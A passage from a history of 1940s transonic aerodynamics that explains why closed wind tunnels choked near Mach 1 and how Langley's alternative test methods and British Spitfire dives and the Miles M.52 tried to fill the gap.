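The Soviet Union's central aerodynamics institute, TsAGI, later tested the BI's shape in a wind tunnel and found that at high speed the aircraft tended to pitch down, or tuck, with more force than the elevators could overcome. The tests don't establish that tuck caused Bakhchivandzhi's crash, though many accounts treat it as the cause, because nobody knows how fast he was flying. Tuck would be a convincing explanation at Mach 0.75 and a much weaker one at 0.63. Sobolev (2025), in *Documentary History of the First Soviet Jet Plane BI*, a study of documents from three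 Moscow archives, still calls the cause unclear and proposes a new hypothesis.

Soviet factories were building a first series of BIs during the test flights. The crash ended the plan to put the aircraft into service, including an order for 40 to 50 more.

### Counting the losses

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the pilots killed by compressibility. Plane & Pilot writes that the P-38's dives led to pilot losses, and World War Wings writes that Lockheed lost test aircraft and pilots, but neither gives a number.

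The records probably could not support a count of combat losses caused by compressibility. If a fighter dived into the ground over Germany, witnesses might have seen only the dive, and the pilot could have been wounded, short of oxygen, or flying an aircraft with battle damage. A shock wave, gunfire or an abrupt recovery could have torn off a wing or tail. Historians still disagree even about what caused Virden's and Bakhchivandzhi's deaths in testing, although Lockheed had Virden's wreckage and witnesses in Glendale, and Soviet investigators knew exactly what Bakhchivandzhi's orders were.

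## Why the wind tunnels choked, 1929 to 1945

Test pilots had to find the fighters' Mach limits in flight because no wind tunnel of the early 1940s could give reliable figures for a complete aircraft much above Mach 0.8. Some tunnels were underpowered, but the more basic limit came from the model itself, and a larger motor could not remove it. The model narrows the passage for the air, which sets a maximum speed for the whole tunnel, and a tunnel that has reached this speed is choked.

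More than a century earlier, Saint-Venant and Wantzel in France had worked out that gas in a channel cannot go faster than sound at the channel's narrowest point, however high the pressure behind it. Steam turbine designers used the same theory to make steam supersonic by widening the nozzle after its narrowest point. But aerodynamicists of the 1920s and 1930s did not know how a model in the channel would change the speeds they could reach.

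### How a model chokes a tunnel

A closed wind tunnel is a duct with solid walls, and the same mass of air has to pass every point along it each second. That mass is the air's density times its speed times the area of the passage, so small changes in the three must cancel:

dρ/ρ + dV/V + dA/A = 0

Since dρ/ρ = −M² × dV/V, this becomes

dA/A = −(1 − M²) × dV/V

Air therefore speeds up where the passage narrows if the flow is below Mach 1, and where it widens if the flow is above Mach 1. At exactly Mach 1 the change in area must be zero, so air can pass through the speed of sound only where the passage is narrowest.

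With a model in place, the narrowest part of the tunnel is the space between the model and the walls. As the operator raises the power, the air there eventually reaches the speed of sound all the way across. The fan draws air through by lowering the pressure downstream, but a change in pressure travels at the speed of sound and cannot move upstream through air already moving that fast. More power therefore no longer speeds up the air ahead of the model. *Wall Interference in a Two-Dimensional-Flow Wind Tunnel*, a theoretical study by Allen and Vincenti from the NACA's Ames laboratory, states that the extra power only lengthens a region of supersonic flow that lies behind the narrowest point and ends in a shock wave.

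The size of the model decides when this happens. Each square foot of passage carries the most air at Mach 1, because below that speed the air speeds up proportionally more than it thins, and above it the reverse is true. If A is the area of the tunnel ahead of the model, where the air moves at Mach M, and A* is the area in which the same air would just reach the speed of sound, then

A/A* = (1/M) × [(5 + M²)/6]³

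At Mach 0.8 the bracket is 0.94, its cube is 0.831, and A/A* is 1.038. The air therefore needs at least 96.3 percent of the tunnel's area to get past the model, so the blockage, the share of the cross-section taken up by the model and its supports, cannot exceed 3.7 percent.

| Test Mach number | Largest possible blockage (percent) | Frontal area in an 8-foot round tunnel (square inches) |
|---|---|---|
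| 0.70 | 8.6 | 624 |
| 0.80 | 3.7 | 267 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 64 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 2.4 |

To avoid choking the tunnel, a model's frontal area must shrink to about a quarter each time the gap between the test speed and Mach 1 is halved. The wing of the one-sixth-scale P-38 model took up roughly 2.4 percent of the cross-section of Langley's 8-foot tunnel, enough on its own to choke it at about Mach 0.84. The pod, engine housings and supports would have lowered the choking speed further.

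Allen and Vincenti expected real tunnels to choke slightly earlier than the formula predicts, because the air's speed is not quite uniform between the model and the wall, and because the slow air in the boundary layer makes the model effectively thicker.

In 1929, in Langley's first small high-speed tunnel, Jacobs and Stack reached higher speeds with a model in an open test section than in an enclosed one, because the edges of an open jet can bulge outward and make room for the model. They gave up the open section, partly because the flow pulsated and partly because they could not tell how much the forces changed where the aerofoil passed through the edge of the jet. No one needed the extra speed at the time, either. Stack later traced the slotted tunnels of the late 1940s, whose walls were partly open, back to this experiment.

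### Power, blockage and choking

An engineer whose tunnel gave no useful data above a certain speed could have any of three problems, and they needed different remedies.

| Problem | What the operator sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little power | The speed stops rising with the motor at full power | A stronger motor |
| Blockage | The speed keeps rising, but air passes the model faster than the instruments indicate | A correction, or a smaller model |
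| Choking | The speed stops rising with power to spare, while the forces on the model may keep changing | A smaller model, or smaller supports |

Langley's 8-foot tunnel was short of power. Its 8,000-horsepower motor could push air past a typical model at about Mach 0.75, and most tests stopped there, before the tunnel choked. According to Corneliussen's *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture*, the laboratory's 16-foot tunnel opened on December 5, 1941, and had 16,000 horsepower, the most that Langley could supply. It reached only about Mach 0.7, even with the smallest models.

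The 16-foot tunnel was meant for full-size propellers and engine nacelles, the housings around the engines. Construction was well advanced when the engineers realised that a full-size nacelle would choke this tunnel too, at speeds as low as Mach 0.6. By the formula, choking at that speed takes a blockage of 16 percent of the tunnel's cross-section, or about 32 square feet. The nacelle would also have badly distorted the measurements at lower speeds. Langley tested only a few full-size nacelles, mainly to improve the cooling of radial engines.

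The small 11-inch and 24-inch tunnels had the opposite problem. They had enough power to choke with any model, and the staff could see this in their results. In some published plots the drag coefficient curve ends in a vertical line, because the tunnel's speed had stopped rising while the drag on the model kept increasing. A reader could easily have mistaken the line for a property of the aerofoil.

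Langley's engineers knew that data from a choked tunnel were wrong, so they usually ended their plots about 0.03 below the choking Mach number. They did not fully understand choking and rarely used the word. They thought of it as very severe blockage.

### Correcting for blockage

Blockage affects a test long before the tunnel chokes. Air can't move aside as freely in the tunnel as it can in flight, so it speeds up as it squeezes past the model, and the model meets faster air than the upstream instruments indicate. The model's wake adds to the error. Air in the wake is slower and less dense, so the rest of the air has to move faster to carry the same total mass.

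British researchers had already worked out corrections for this at low speed. Allen and Vincenti extended them to high speed and found that the error from the model's thickness grows in proportion to 1/(1 − M²)^1.5. Duncan (1949), in *A Simple Approach to Wind Tunnel Constriction Effect*, reached the same factor by a shorter argument starting from conservation of mass. The factor is 2.7 at Mach 0.7, 4.6 at Mach 0.8 and 12 at Mach 0.9.

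At low speed, an aerofoil 12 percent as thick as its chord, with a chord a quarter of the tunnel's height, raises the air's speed by about 0.3 percent, which an engineer could ignore. At a nominal Mach 0.8 the increase is 1.4 percent, so the true Mach number is about 0.81. By Allen and Vincenti's formula, the wake adds another 0.2 percent if the drag coefficient is 0.01, and 1.1 percent if a shock stall has raised the coefficient to 0.05. The wake therefore matters most during a shock stall, which is the behaviour the engineers want to study.

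The same aerofoil blocks 3 percent of the tunnel, so it chokes the tunnel at about Mach 0.82. The thickness correction does not show this, because it grows smoothly and becomes infinite only at Mach 1. An engineer who relied on the correction alone could make a modest adjustment to data that were already almost useless.

The theory also assumes a small model. Herriot made the same assumption in collecting the available corrections for wings and bodies in closed tunnels. Allen and Vincenti could check their formulas only against low-speed tests, because they found no data at high enough Mach numbers to test the compressibility part of the theory. In the low-speed tests, corrected results from aerofoils of different sizes mostly agreed. They agreed even when the chord equalled the tunnel's height, but Allen and Vincenti put that down to luck.

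Langley had tried to measure the correction directly in 1938. Engineers at the 8-foot tunnel tested aerofoils of the same shape but different chords, and compared the pressures with low-speed results and theory. The corrections rose so steeply near choking that the engineers left out the data points at the highest speeds. They never published the work because too much in it was uncertain, but they used the corrections in some later reports.

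The National Physical Laboratory in Britain reduced the interference by building a tunnel with flexible walls, which the operators bent to follow the path that air would take around the aerofoil in free flight. This worked until the shock wave from the aerofoil reached a wall, which usually happened above about Mach 0.85 with a low-drag section 12 percent thick.

### Why choked data cannot be corrected

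Correcting a measurement for blockage means treating it as if it were taken at a slightly higher speed. This makes sense only if the model in the tunnel behaves as it would in free air at that higher speed. Allen and Vincenti gave two reasons why a model in a choked tunnel does not behave this way.

In their more ambitious argument, they imagined making the tunnel taller and taller. Its choking Mach number would approach 1, so if choked flow matches any flight condition, it must be flight at exactly the speed of sound. But they argued that air cannot flow steadily past a wing at that speed. Each stream of air is narrowest at Mach 1, so it would have to widen whether it sped up or slowed down. The widening would add up from one stream to the next, and the disturbance would grow with distance from the wing. If no stream changed speed, the pressure would be the same everywhere and nothing would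 turn the air around the wing.

This argument goes too far, because aerodynamicists have since calculated steady flows at exactly Mach 1. The other argument is simpler and stronger. An engineer can correct for the tunnel walls only if they speed up the air by about the same amount everywhere near the model. When a tunnel is close to choking, the model's influence reaches the walls, and their effect varies so much from place to place that no single corrected speed can describe the flow.

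Once a tunnel chokes, the forces on the model also depend on the motor's power. More power lengthens the supersonic region behind the narrowest point, which changes the forces without changing the indicated speed. Two tests at the same recorded Mach number could therefore measure different forces.

Allen and Vincenti thought that corrections were also doubtful over some range of speeds below choking, but did not know how wide that range was. Langley used a margin of 0.03 as a working rule, and no theory supported that exact figure.

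### The water channel and Byrne's rule

In 1940 the engineers at the 8-foot tunnel built a small water channel to see what happened during choking. Shallow water with a free surface behaves in some ways like a gas, with its depth corresponding to the gas's density and its surface waves to sound. The equivalent of the Mach number is the water's speed divided by the wave speed. Waves on water one inch deep travel at about 20 inches per second, slowly enough for an observer to follow the flow by eye. W. J. Orlin developed the channel, which ran at about three feet per second, and its flow patterns agreed well with schlieren photographs of air.

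Robert Byrne, of the same group, then compared the choking speeds of the many models that Langley had tested in its small tunnels. In *Experimental constriction effects in high-speed wind tunnels* (1946), he found that the choking Mach number depended mainly on the model's largest cross-section and little on its shape, which confirmed the area rule worked out above. Allen and Vincenti reached the same rule independently at Ames. They gave a fuller theory, but no choking measurements to support it.

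The model's shape hardly affects when the tunnel chokes, even though a blunt body makes the air reach the speed of sound at a much lower stream speed than a slender one does. Matthews and Wright (1948), in *Investigation of Flow Conditions and the Nature of the Wall-Constriction Effect*, explained this with later tests in the water channel. They measured the depth at many points around several models, all 2.88 inches thick, in a channel 20 inches wide. Around a slab with parallel sides and rounded ends, the water first reached wave speed when the stream was at Mach 0.525, but the channel did not choke until 0.608. Around an ordinary aerofoil, the water first reached wave speed at 0.637 and the channel choked at 0.646.

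The water near the slab reached wave speed early, but most of the water between the slab and the walls was still much slower, so the stream could go a good deal faster before the whole gap reached wave speed. Around the aerofoil, the water did not reach wave speed until late, and by then the rest of the gap was already at Mach 0.90 to 0.95. A small further increase in speed choked the channel. The lines of equal Mach number, which normally curve back to the model, straightened until they ran from its thickest part to the wall.

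Matthews and Wright also tested one five-inch aerofoil in water channels 20 and 7.5 inches wide, and the supersonic pocket around it was larger in the narrower channel. The pocket did not touch the walls, but the walls increased the pressure differences in the slower water around it, which made it grow. This contradicted some engineers, who had argued that nearby walls would slow any supersonic air around a model because a narrowing passage slows a supersonic flow.

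Matthews and Wright were more hopeful than Allen and Vincenti, concluding that an approximate correction seemed possible right up to the point of choking. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the mechanism. Their Reynolds number was only about 80,000, equivalent in air to a wing with a chord of a tenth of an inch, and they treated the results as qualitative. Water also differs from air in how its wave speed changes with depth.

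In the narrow channel, there was one exception to the rule that extra power has no effect upstream. More power thinned the boundary layer on the floor, which widened the effective passage and raised the choking Mach number from 0.795 to 0.830. The effect would normally be much smaller in a wind tunnel, where the boundary layer carries a far smaller share of the flow.

### More power and smaller models

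Stack began pressing for a stronger motor soon after he took charge of the 8-foot tunnel in 1939. His group first estimated that 12,000 horsepower would take the empty tunnel to Mach 1, with a margin for models. By 1942 the proposal had grown to 18,000 horsepower because the engineers also wanted low supersonic speeds. Nobody had designed the supports or test section that the extra power would require. Langley's managers and NACA headquarters approved the plan based mainly on informal discussions, and the engineers expected to work out the details later.

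Byrne's rule showed how small the models would have to be. Thin wings of about three feet in span would allow tests to about Mach 0.95. But the usual supports, struts running from the model to the tunnel's walls or floor, limited tests to lower speeds because they blocked more of the tunnel than a small model did. With a typical arrangement, the 16-foot tunnel choked at about Mach 0.8.

Becker began working on the support problem before he left the 8-foot tunnel in July 1943 to run the 16-foot one. He first thought of fixing half a wing to the tunnel's side wall, which would need no strut. But the boundary layer on the wall was several inches thick and would have spoiled the flow over the inner part of a small wing. Mounting the half-wing on a plate just clear of the wall would have avoided the boundary layer, but the flow on the two sides of the plate would have been unequal.

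His solution was to put the plate down the middle of the tunnel, with half of the wing on each side. The plate's own boundary layer was thin, and the plate did not disturb the flow over the wing because it lay where the air would have divided evenly without it. It did not lower the choking speed either, since each side acted as a separate test section without struts. Becker described the idea to Stack in mid-1944, and the plate was ready when the 8-foot tunnel restarted with its new motor in February 1945.

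The first wings tested on the plate were part of research for the Army's first high-speed jet bomber. They spanned 38 inches, with a six-inch chord at the root and a thickness of 10 percent of the chord. The tunnel choked at about Mach 0.95, and the engineers trusted their data up to about Mach 0.93. The Army received detailed pressure and drag measurements that summer. German engineers had used a similar small-model method in 1943 and 1944, holding aerofoils with a one-foot chord between thin end plates on wires in a tunnel 2.7 metres across.

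A plate suits a wing but not a complete aircraft, and the engineers were learning that the worst transonic problems came from how wings and bodies affected each other. They mounted complete models on a sting, a rod that holds the model from behind. The sting itself blocked little of the tunnel, but the strut that carried it, further back, was large enough to choke the tunnel. Draley, Wright and others at Langley lined the walls around the model so that the passage was narrowest there and wider at the strut. Later they measured the forces with small electrical balances inside the models. The strut no longer had to connect to a balance outside the tunnel, so they could move it downstream to where the tunnel widened anyway, and they no longer needed the liner.

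The first complete aircraft Langley tested on the new stings were the D-558-1 and the X-1, both built to explore transonic flight. The tests reached about Mach 0.92 before either aircraft had flown at high speed.

Small models had lower Reynolds numbers than full-size aircraft. A wing with an average chord of four inches in ordinary air at Mach 0.95 has a Reynolds number of about 1.5 million, compared with 12 million for the P-38 at 30,000 feet. Becker estimated that Langley's small models had about a fifth of the research aircraft's Reynolds number, and thought this close enough for useful comparisons with flight. But a small model at the right Mach number could still give the wrong speed for a shock stall, because the stall depends on friction.

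### The gap that remained

Becker reckoned that the work on choking had shrunk the range closed tunnels could not test to between Mach 0.95 and about 1.1, roughly a third of the earlier gap. The lower figure is slightly optimistic, since the engineers trusted their data only to 0.92 or 0.93, and the upper figure was an estimate. In December 1947, Langley fitted the 8-foot tunnel with a plaster lining that narrowed and then widened the passage to produce a smooth stream at Mach 1.2. The engineers traced each small disturbance in the stream to its source on the wall and reshaped the plaster there by minute amounts. They thought the same method would work at Mach 1.1 but did not expect to get much closer to Mach 1.

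Shock waves set this upper limit. In a supersonic stream, a shock wave forms ahead of the model and spreads to the walls, which reflect it. Near Mach 1 the wave is almost perpendicular to the stream, so its reflection hits the back of the model and changes the forces on it. At higher speeds the wave slants back sharply, and the reflection passes behind the model.

Using even smaller models was not a practical way to close the gap. At Mach 0.98, a model and its support in the 8-foot tunnel could have had a combined frontal area of at most 2.4 square inches. Later tests suggest that even this would have been too large for accurate work. *Effect of blockage ratio on drag and pressure distributions* gives results for 13 streamlined bodies at speeds up to Mach 1.02 in two tunnels. Near Mach 1, the walls still affected the measurements even when the blockage fell from 0.034 percent to 0.017 percent.

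## Substitutes for the wind tunnel and why they disagreed, 1940 to 1949

Langley's engineers needed data near Mach 1 before any wind tunnel could supply them. During the 1940s they tried full-scale dives, small models on the wing of a diving aircraft, a hump on a tunnel floor, bodies dropped from bombers, rocket-launched models and a whirling blade. All these methods avoided or reduced the choking that limited ordinary tunnels, but each had its own errors. By mid-1946 the results disagreed so much that aircraft companies were asking the NACA about it.

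### The Brewster dive of 1940

In the spring of 1940 a Navy pilot dived a Brewster XF2A-2 fighter vertically over Chesapeake Bay to about 575 mph, its terminal velocity, and then pulled up at its design load. Langley's flight engineers had fitted instruments to record the pressures around one section of the inner wing. Becker and Stack, watching through binoculars from a beach, were very worried because they had seen in the tunnel what a shock wave did to a wing, but the pilot had no undue difficulty.

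The engineers compared the recorded pressures with tests of a similar aerofoil in a small Langley tunnel, at speeds up to Mach 0.74. The results differed mainly in the position of the shock wave. Becker blamed this mostly on irregularities in the aircraft's wing, some of which appeared only when the air loads bent its skin. The Reynolds number in flight was about ten times that in the tunnel, which could also have moved the shock wave. One comparison was not enough to separate the two causes.

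Langley's engineers were satisfied that the tunnel was reliable up to about Mach 0.75 and concluded that future flight tests would need wings with thicker skins. Stack and Becker became convinced that diving an aircraft close to its structural limits was not an acceptable way to do research, which helped persuade Stack that the NACA needed a special research aircraft.

### Models on the wing of a diving aircraft

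Robert Gilruth, who led Langley's flight research section, found another use for diving aircraft. In 1944 he proposed putting small models in the supersonic air over their wings. P-51 pilots had told him that in the right sunlight they could see the shadowy edges of shock waves on their wings, in dives to only about Mach 0.75. The air ahead of those shock waves was supersonic, and it had no tunnel walls around it.

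Hansen (1987), in *Engineer in Charge*, a history of the Langley laboratory, writes that the Brewster dives revealed regions of transonic flow 10 to 20 times larger than tunnel tests had predicted. Becker's version is more likely: the wing was 10 to 20 times larger than the tunnel models. The difference in size also explains why the tunnel engineers had not thought of the method, since the supersonic region on their small models was far too small to hold another model.

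Gilruth's engineers stood a small wing upright on the upper surface of a P-51D's wing and connected it to a balance in the gun compartment. The pilot dived to about Mach 0.81. During the dive, the air passing the model went from subsonic to about Mach 1.3 according to Becker, or 1.4 according to Hansen. At 20,000 feet, for example, the aircraft would fly at 573 mph while the air over that part of its wing moved at about 845 mph.

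The specialists in Langley's high-speed tunnels had spent 15 years learning to produce uniform airstreams, and most of them disliked the idea. They objected that:

- the air's speed varied along the aircraft's wing and with height above it
- the model's base sat in the wing's boundary layer
- the wing's own shock wave could pass over the model
- air could leak through the gap between the model and the wing
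- the Reynolds number was lower than in even their smallest tunnel tests

A rough calculation supports the first objection. Air that follows a curved surface moves more slowly the further it is from the surface, and for small heights

fractional loss of speed = height / radius of curvature

If the wing's surface curves with a radius of 10 feet and the model is six inches tall, the air at the model's tip is about 5 percent slower than at its base, so the tip is at about Mach 1.03 when the base is at Mach 1.10. A sudden rise in the model's drag at one Mach number would therefore look more gradual in the measurements. The last objection was also sound, because a model with a two-inch chord in the 20,000-foot example would have a Reynolds number of about 0.6 million, a twentieth of that of a P-38's wing.

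Gilruth accepted most of these points but argued that any transonic data were better than none, and that similar problems had never stopped tunnel engineers from trying new methods. He set four conditions for a valid test. The air's speed had to vary little along the wing. It also had to vary little with height, up to just above the model's tip. The boundary layer had to be thin where the model met the wing. The wing's shock wave had to be far enough back that its effect could not spread forward through the boundary layer to the model's base. His engineers reshaped the surface of the P-51's wing to meet these conditions.

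The first results won over many of the critics. They gave the NACA its first continuous curves of lift, drag and pitching moment through Mach 1, and the trends were what the tunnel engineers expected. That agreement was encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody had reliable measurements at Mach 1 to check the results against.

### The bump

A hump in a tunnel also speeds up the air over it, so engineers could use the same method without an aircraft. Becker's group at Langley's 16-foot tunnel tried this early in 1946 with a large aerofoil that spanned the tunnel. The aerofoil absorbed so much power that the air above it reached only about Mach 1.0. One of the group, G. Heiser, thought a short section fixed to the tunnel floor would do much better, but it would have needed a system to remove the floor's boundary layer. Becker and his colleagues decided the idea was not worth the cost.

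Lockheed, Ames and another group at Langley went ahead with the floor-mounted version, soon known as the transonic bump, and reached about Mach 1.3. It largely replaced the wing-flow method over the next few years. A tunnel could run for much longer than a dive and did not endanger a pilot. But the bump also had a curved surface and a boundary layer, and the models mounted on it were small, so most of the objections to Gilruth's method still applied.

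### Dropped bodies

John Crowley and Floyd Thompson, of Langley's flight research section, suggested in 1942 that the NACA drop a wing model on a bomb-shaped body from high altitude. German engineers had done this in 1941, though it is unclear whether Crowley and Thompson knew. Their body was a pipe 12 feet long and 10 inches across, partly filled with concrete. An aircraft had to carry it to 40,000 feet, and the staff had to dig it out of a muddy bombing range. Langley also lacked the radar and radio equipment to measure the body's flight accurately, and soon gave up.

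The NACA tried again after William Farren, the director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, visited Washington in December 1943 and described British drops. Radar and radio instruments had improved greatly by then. A B-29 bomber released the new bodies at 30,000 feet, and instruments inside them radioed back force measurements.

The principle is simple. Gravity pulls equally on a falling body and on an accelerometer inside it, so the accelerometer registers only the force of the air:

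drag = weight of the body × accelerometer reading in g

The height of the drop limited the speed. Even with no drag, a body released at 30,000 feet from an aircraft flying at 250 mph would reach the speed of sound only after falling about 15,000 feet, and would hit the sea at about Mach 1.3. Becker lists Mach 1.3 as the highest useful speed for the method, but a real body, slowed by drag, would probably need a higher release to reach it.

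Theodore von Kármán pointed out that an accelerating body also has to accelerate some of the air around it, so its drag might differ from the drag in steady flight at the same Mach number. Langley tested this by dropping bodies of identical shape but different weights, which gained speed at different rates, and found the effect negligible. The NACA trusted the drag figures enough to use them in estimating the power a transonic research aircraft would need. The method's main weakness was that it measured little except drag at zero lift.

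### Rocket models

In 1945 Langley began launching rocket models from Wallops Island, on the Atlantic coast of Virginia. An early model weighed about 40 pounds, and about half of that was the rocket motor. It reached its top speed of about Mach 1.4 at only 2,000 feet, then coasted upward and fell into the sea. Later models flew faster.

The engineers could work out the drag from how quickly the model slowed down after its motor burned out. Doppler radar measured the speed from the ground, so for some tests the model needed no complex instruments. The measurement had to be fast, because if drag averaged twice the model's weight, a model climbing vertically would slow from Mach 1.4 to Mach 0.9 in about six seconds.

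Rocket models flew in dense air without walls or a curved surface nearby. A model with a one-foot chord would have a Reynolds number of about 7 million at Mach 1 near sea level. From the summer of 1945 the engineers launched series of models that differed in only one feature, which let them isolate its effect. According to Hansen, the tunnel groups had no scientific objection to the method, although it was poorly suited to measuring pressure in detail or making the flow visible.

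They did object to the cost. Every launch destroyed a model, often with expensive instruments inside. Langley used 386 models between 1947 and 1949, which Becker thought was roughly what ten major wind tunnels would need, so the workshops fell behind on models and instruments for the tunnels. The rocket engineers replied that a single flight provided enough important data to make the method at least as good value as a tunnel. Neither Becker nor Hansen gives costs that would settle the argument.

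### The annular tunnel

Coleman Donaldson, a Langley engineer, proposed in late 1944 to test an aerofoil by whirling it as a single blade around a ring-shaped passage at up to the speed of sound. The blade's ends nearly touched the walls, so the air flowed past it much as it would past a very long wing. The air could not choke, because there was only more of the ring in front of the blade and behind it. A slow flow along the passage carried the blade's wake away before the blade came round again.

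The hard part was measuring pressures on an aerofoil moving that fast. Blake Corson, of the 16-foot tunnel group, had proposed a device in 1943 that carried pressures from a rotating shaft to stationary instruments, and the group had already used it on a compressor. The annular tunnel's first successful runs, early in 1947, produced the first pressure measurements over an aerofoil at Mach 1.

The tunnel could test only simple aerofoils, and Langley tested five in five years. The engineers never ran it above Mach 1 because they worried about its structure. Later measurements from other tunnels and from the X-1 research aircraft showed that its pressure readings were uniformly slightly too high, and nobody ever found out why. Langley closed it in 1952.

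The NACA nevertheless announced it prominently in May 1949, with Stack as the speaker. In 1954 the agency admitted that the publicity had helped explain away rumours of a different kind of transonic tunnel, a successful one that Langley was rushing to complete at the time of the announcement. Becker doubted that the announcement diverted much attention, because too many outsiders already knew about the other tunnel.

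### "No new conclusions"

The table gives Becker's figures for the highest useful Mach numbers.

| Method | Highest useful Mach number | Main measurements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on an aircraft's wing | 1.3 | Lift, drag, pitching moment | Uneven airflow, very low Reynolds number |
| Bump | 1.3 | Lift, drag, pitching moment | Uneven airflow, low Reynolds number |
| Dropped bodies | 1.3 | Drag at zero lift | Little information about lift |
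| Rocket models | 1.6 | Drag, control effectiveness | Few details of the flow |
| Annular tunnel | 1.0 | Pressures on aerofoils | Unexplained error in pressure |

Langley's General Aerodynamics Committee discussed the disagreements on 12 July 1946 and appointed a special group to study them, which reported on 17 September. One member, W. H. Phillips, showed that Reynolds number could probably explain significant differences in the transonic drag of straight wings. This is plausible because the methods differed greatly in Reynolds number. In the examples above, the rocket model's is more than ten times that of the model on the P-51's wing, so the same wing could have a different shock stall, and a different drag, in each test.

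The group could not explain the very large differences between the results for complete models with a wing and a fuselage, although the general trends were similar. It recommended testing one particular wing and the shape of the X-2, a planned research aircraft, by every available method. The plan was sensible because engineers could then attribute any disagreement to the methods and not to differences between the models. But nine months later, on 13 June 1947, the group reported "no new conclusions".

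The problem had meanwhile grown worse. Langley's bump was in full use, and its data sometimes disagreed with other results even about the trend. A designer can allow for a drag figure that is 20 percent too high, but a wrong trend could lead him to choose the worse of two wings. Eugene Draley, of the 8-foot tunnel, wrote a memorandum questioning the bump data, especially on stability and control. Most of Langley's aerodynamicists shared his low opinion of the data.

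### Trends and numbers

Thompson, by then Langley's chief of research, presented the laboratory's position himself at an NACA conference in September 1949, which was unusual for someone in his post. He assessed all the methods but focused on the two that used curved surfaces. He said the bump usually gave useful trends or comparisons, but that engineers should not rely on its numbers.

This rule makes sense if the same error affects every model in a series. When two wings of the same size stand in the same uneven air, much of the error cancels in a comparison between them. But the errors cancel only partly when the models differ in shape, as they did when Silsby and Kennedy used the wing-flow method to compare a straight wing with a swept one on half-models of a planned Grumman fighter. Air rises over the front of a bump and descends behind it, which could affect a swept wing differently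 from a straight one.

The best test of the rule came from an NACA study, *A comparison of the aerodynamic characteristics at transonic speeds* (Donlan, Myers and Mattson, 1976). (The date is that of a reprint, and the report's number places the work in 1950.) It compared results from the bump, sting-mounted models in two closed tunnels, and rocket models for four combinations of wing and fuselage, with wings swept back 0, 35, 45 and 60 degrees. The methods essentially agreed on the relative effects of sweep and Mach number, except for drag at zero lift, but their absolute values differed in important ways.

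Thompson's rule was therefore too generous for drag at zero lift, where even the trends did not hold reliably from one method to another. Dropped bodies and rocket models gave better measurements of that drag because they moved through undisturbed air. Designers still needed a bump or a model on an aircraft's wing to compare the lift and pitching moment of several wings through Mach 1, and closed tunnels to measure pressures in detail at lower speeds.

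## British high-speed research aircraft, 1943 to 1948

British engineers also needed data near Mach 1 that their wind tunnels could not supply. Between 1943 and 1948 the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough dived Spitfires fitted with instruments, Miles Aircraft designed a jet to fly faster than sound, and de Havilland built a jet without a horizontal tail.

### Spitfire dives at Farnborough

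Austyn Mair, an RAF technical officer, helped bring Farnborough's high-speed wind tunnel into operation and used it intensively from the end of 1942. According to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *William Austyn Mair*, he also studied compressibility in flight, mostly using Spitfires that Wing Commander Wilson, the chief test pilot, flew in steep but never vertical dives. Wilson let the engineers remove the radio to make room for more instruments.

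A shallower dive is somewhat slower, because at 45 degrees only 71 percent of the aircraft's weight pulls it along its path. But pulling out of a 45-degree dive takes only about 30 percent as much height as pulling out of a vertical dive at the same speed and load. The shallower dive still left little time for measurements, since a Spitfire diving at 45 degrees and 606 mph loses 10,000 feet in 16 seconds.

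50SkyShades' *The Spitfires that nearly broke the sound barrier*, which draws on test pilot Eric Brown's memoirs, dates the start of the fastest dives to late 1943. Squadron Leader Tobin reached 606 mph, or Mach 0.89, in a 45-degree dive in a Mark XI Spitfire. In April 1944 Squadron Leader Martindale took the same aircraft to more than 620 mph, or Mach 0.92. The reduction gear, which made the propeller turn more slowly than the engine, failed, and the propeller tore off.

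Arndt (2008) writes in *The 600 Mph Spitfire* that Martindale glided 20 miles back to base. Arndt credits Martindale, not Tobin, with the 606 mph, so it is uncertain who reached which speed. The figures are at least consistent with each other, because each speed matches its Mach number at about 30,000 feet on a standard day.

The accuracy of the Mach numbers depends mainly on the static port. Below the speed of sound, engineers calculate the Mach number from

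M² = 5 × [(pitot pressure / static pressure)^(2/7) − 1]

If the pressure at the static port were too low by 5 percent of the dynamic pressure, an aircraft at Mach 0.89 would seem to be at Mach 0.92, an error as large as the difference between the two record dives. *Research on High Speed Aerodynamics at the Royal Aircraft Establishment* (1946) describes the flight technique used at Farnborough and compares some of the flight results with tunnel tests.

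Even the lower figure is higher than the Mach 0.86 that Borsodi reached in a P-51D. The Spitfire's wing was thinner than the Mustang's, with a thickness of about 13 percent of its chord at the root and 9.4 percent at the tip. Lednicer, who has published computer studies of wartime fighters, doubts that the wing alone explains the Spitfire's advantage and credits a combination of features.

The speed of each dive depended largely on its angle and starting height. None of these accounts describes a plan to raise the Mach number by fixed amounts. Mair checked the structure because of a rumour that Spitfires flown too fast lost their tails. He found that the tail could withstand the loads, although most of the load in a dive unexpectedly fell on one side. The pilots therefore had some margin at the tail, but his check could not protect them from a failure in the propeller gear.

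### The Miles M.52

In May 1943 Ben Lockspeiser, director of scientific research at the Ministry of Aircraft Production, formed a committee on supersonic flight. A captured German engineer had described plans for an aircraft that could fly at well over 1,000 mph, though according to Key.Aero, Germany had no supersonic aircraft. That December the ministry ordered two airframes of the M.52 jet from Miles, which mostly built training aircraft.

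The M.52's wing was 7.5 percent as thick as its chord at the root and 4 percent at the tip, less than half the P-38's ratios. Its edges were very sharp, and a skin about an eighth of an inch thick carried the bending loads.

The horizontal tail moved as a single piece, with no separate elevator. At low speed, moving an elevator changes the pressure over the whole tail. Once the air over the tail is supersonic, the pressure change cannot travel forward, so only the elevator itself gains or loses lift. Turning the whole tail avoids this. *First UK Supersonic Pilot* takes the design as evidence that Miles's engineers understood why ordinary tails became ineffective near the speed of sound. Hydraulic power moved the tail, so the pilot would not have had to overcome the control forces that had been too strong for P-38 pilots.

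Clark Millikan, a Caltech aerodynamicist, inspected the M.52 project in June 1945 and reported the aircraft's expected speeds. With its first engine, it would reach little more than Mach 0.8 in level flight and just over Mach 1 in a dive. A later version, with an augmenter that compressed extra air and burned fuel in it, would reach about Mach 0.93 in level flight and Mach 1.1 in a dive from 60,000 feet. Miles planned many flights, raising the speed very gradually near Mach 1.

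### Why the ministry cancelled it

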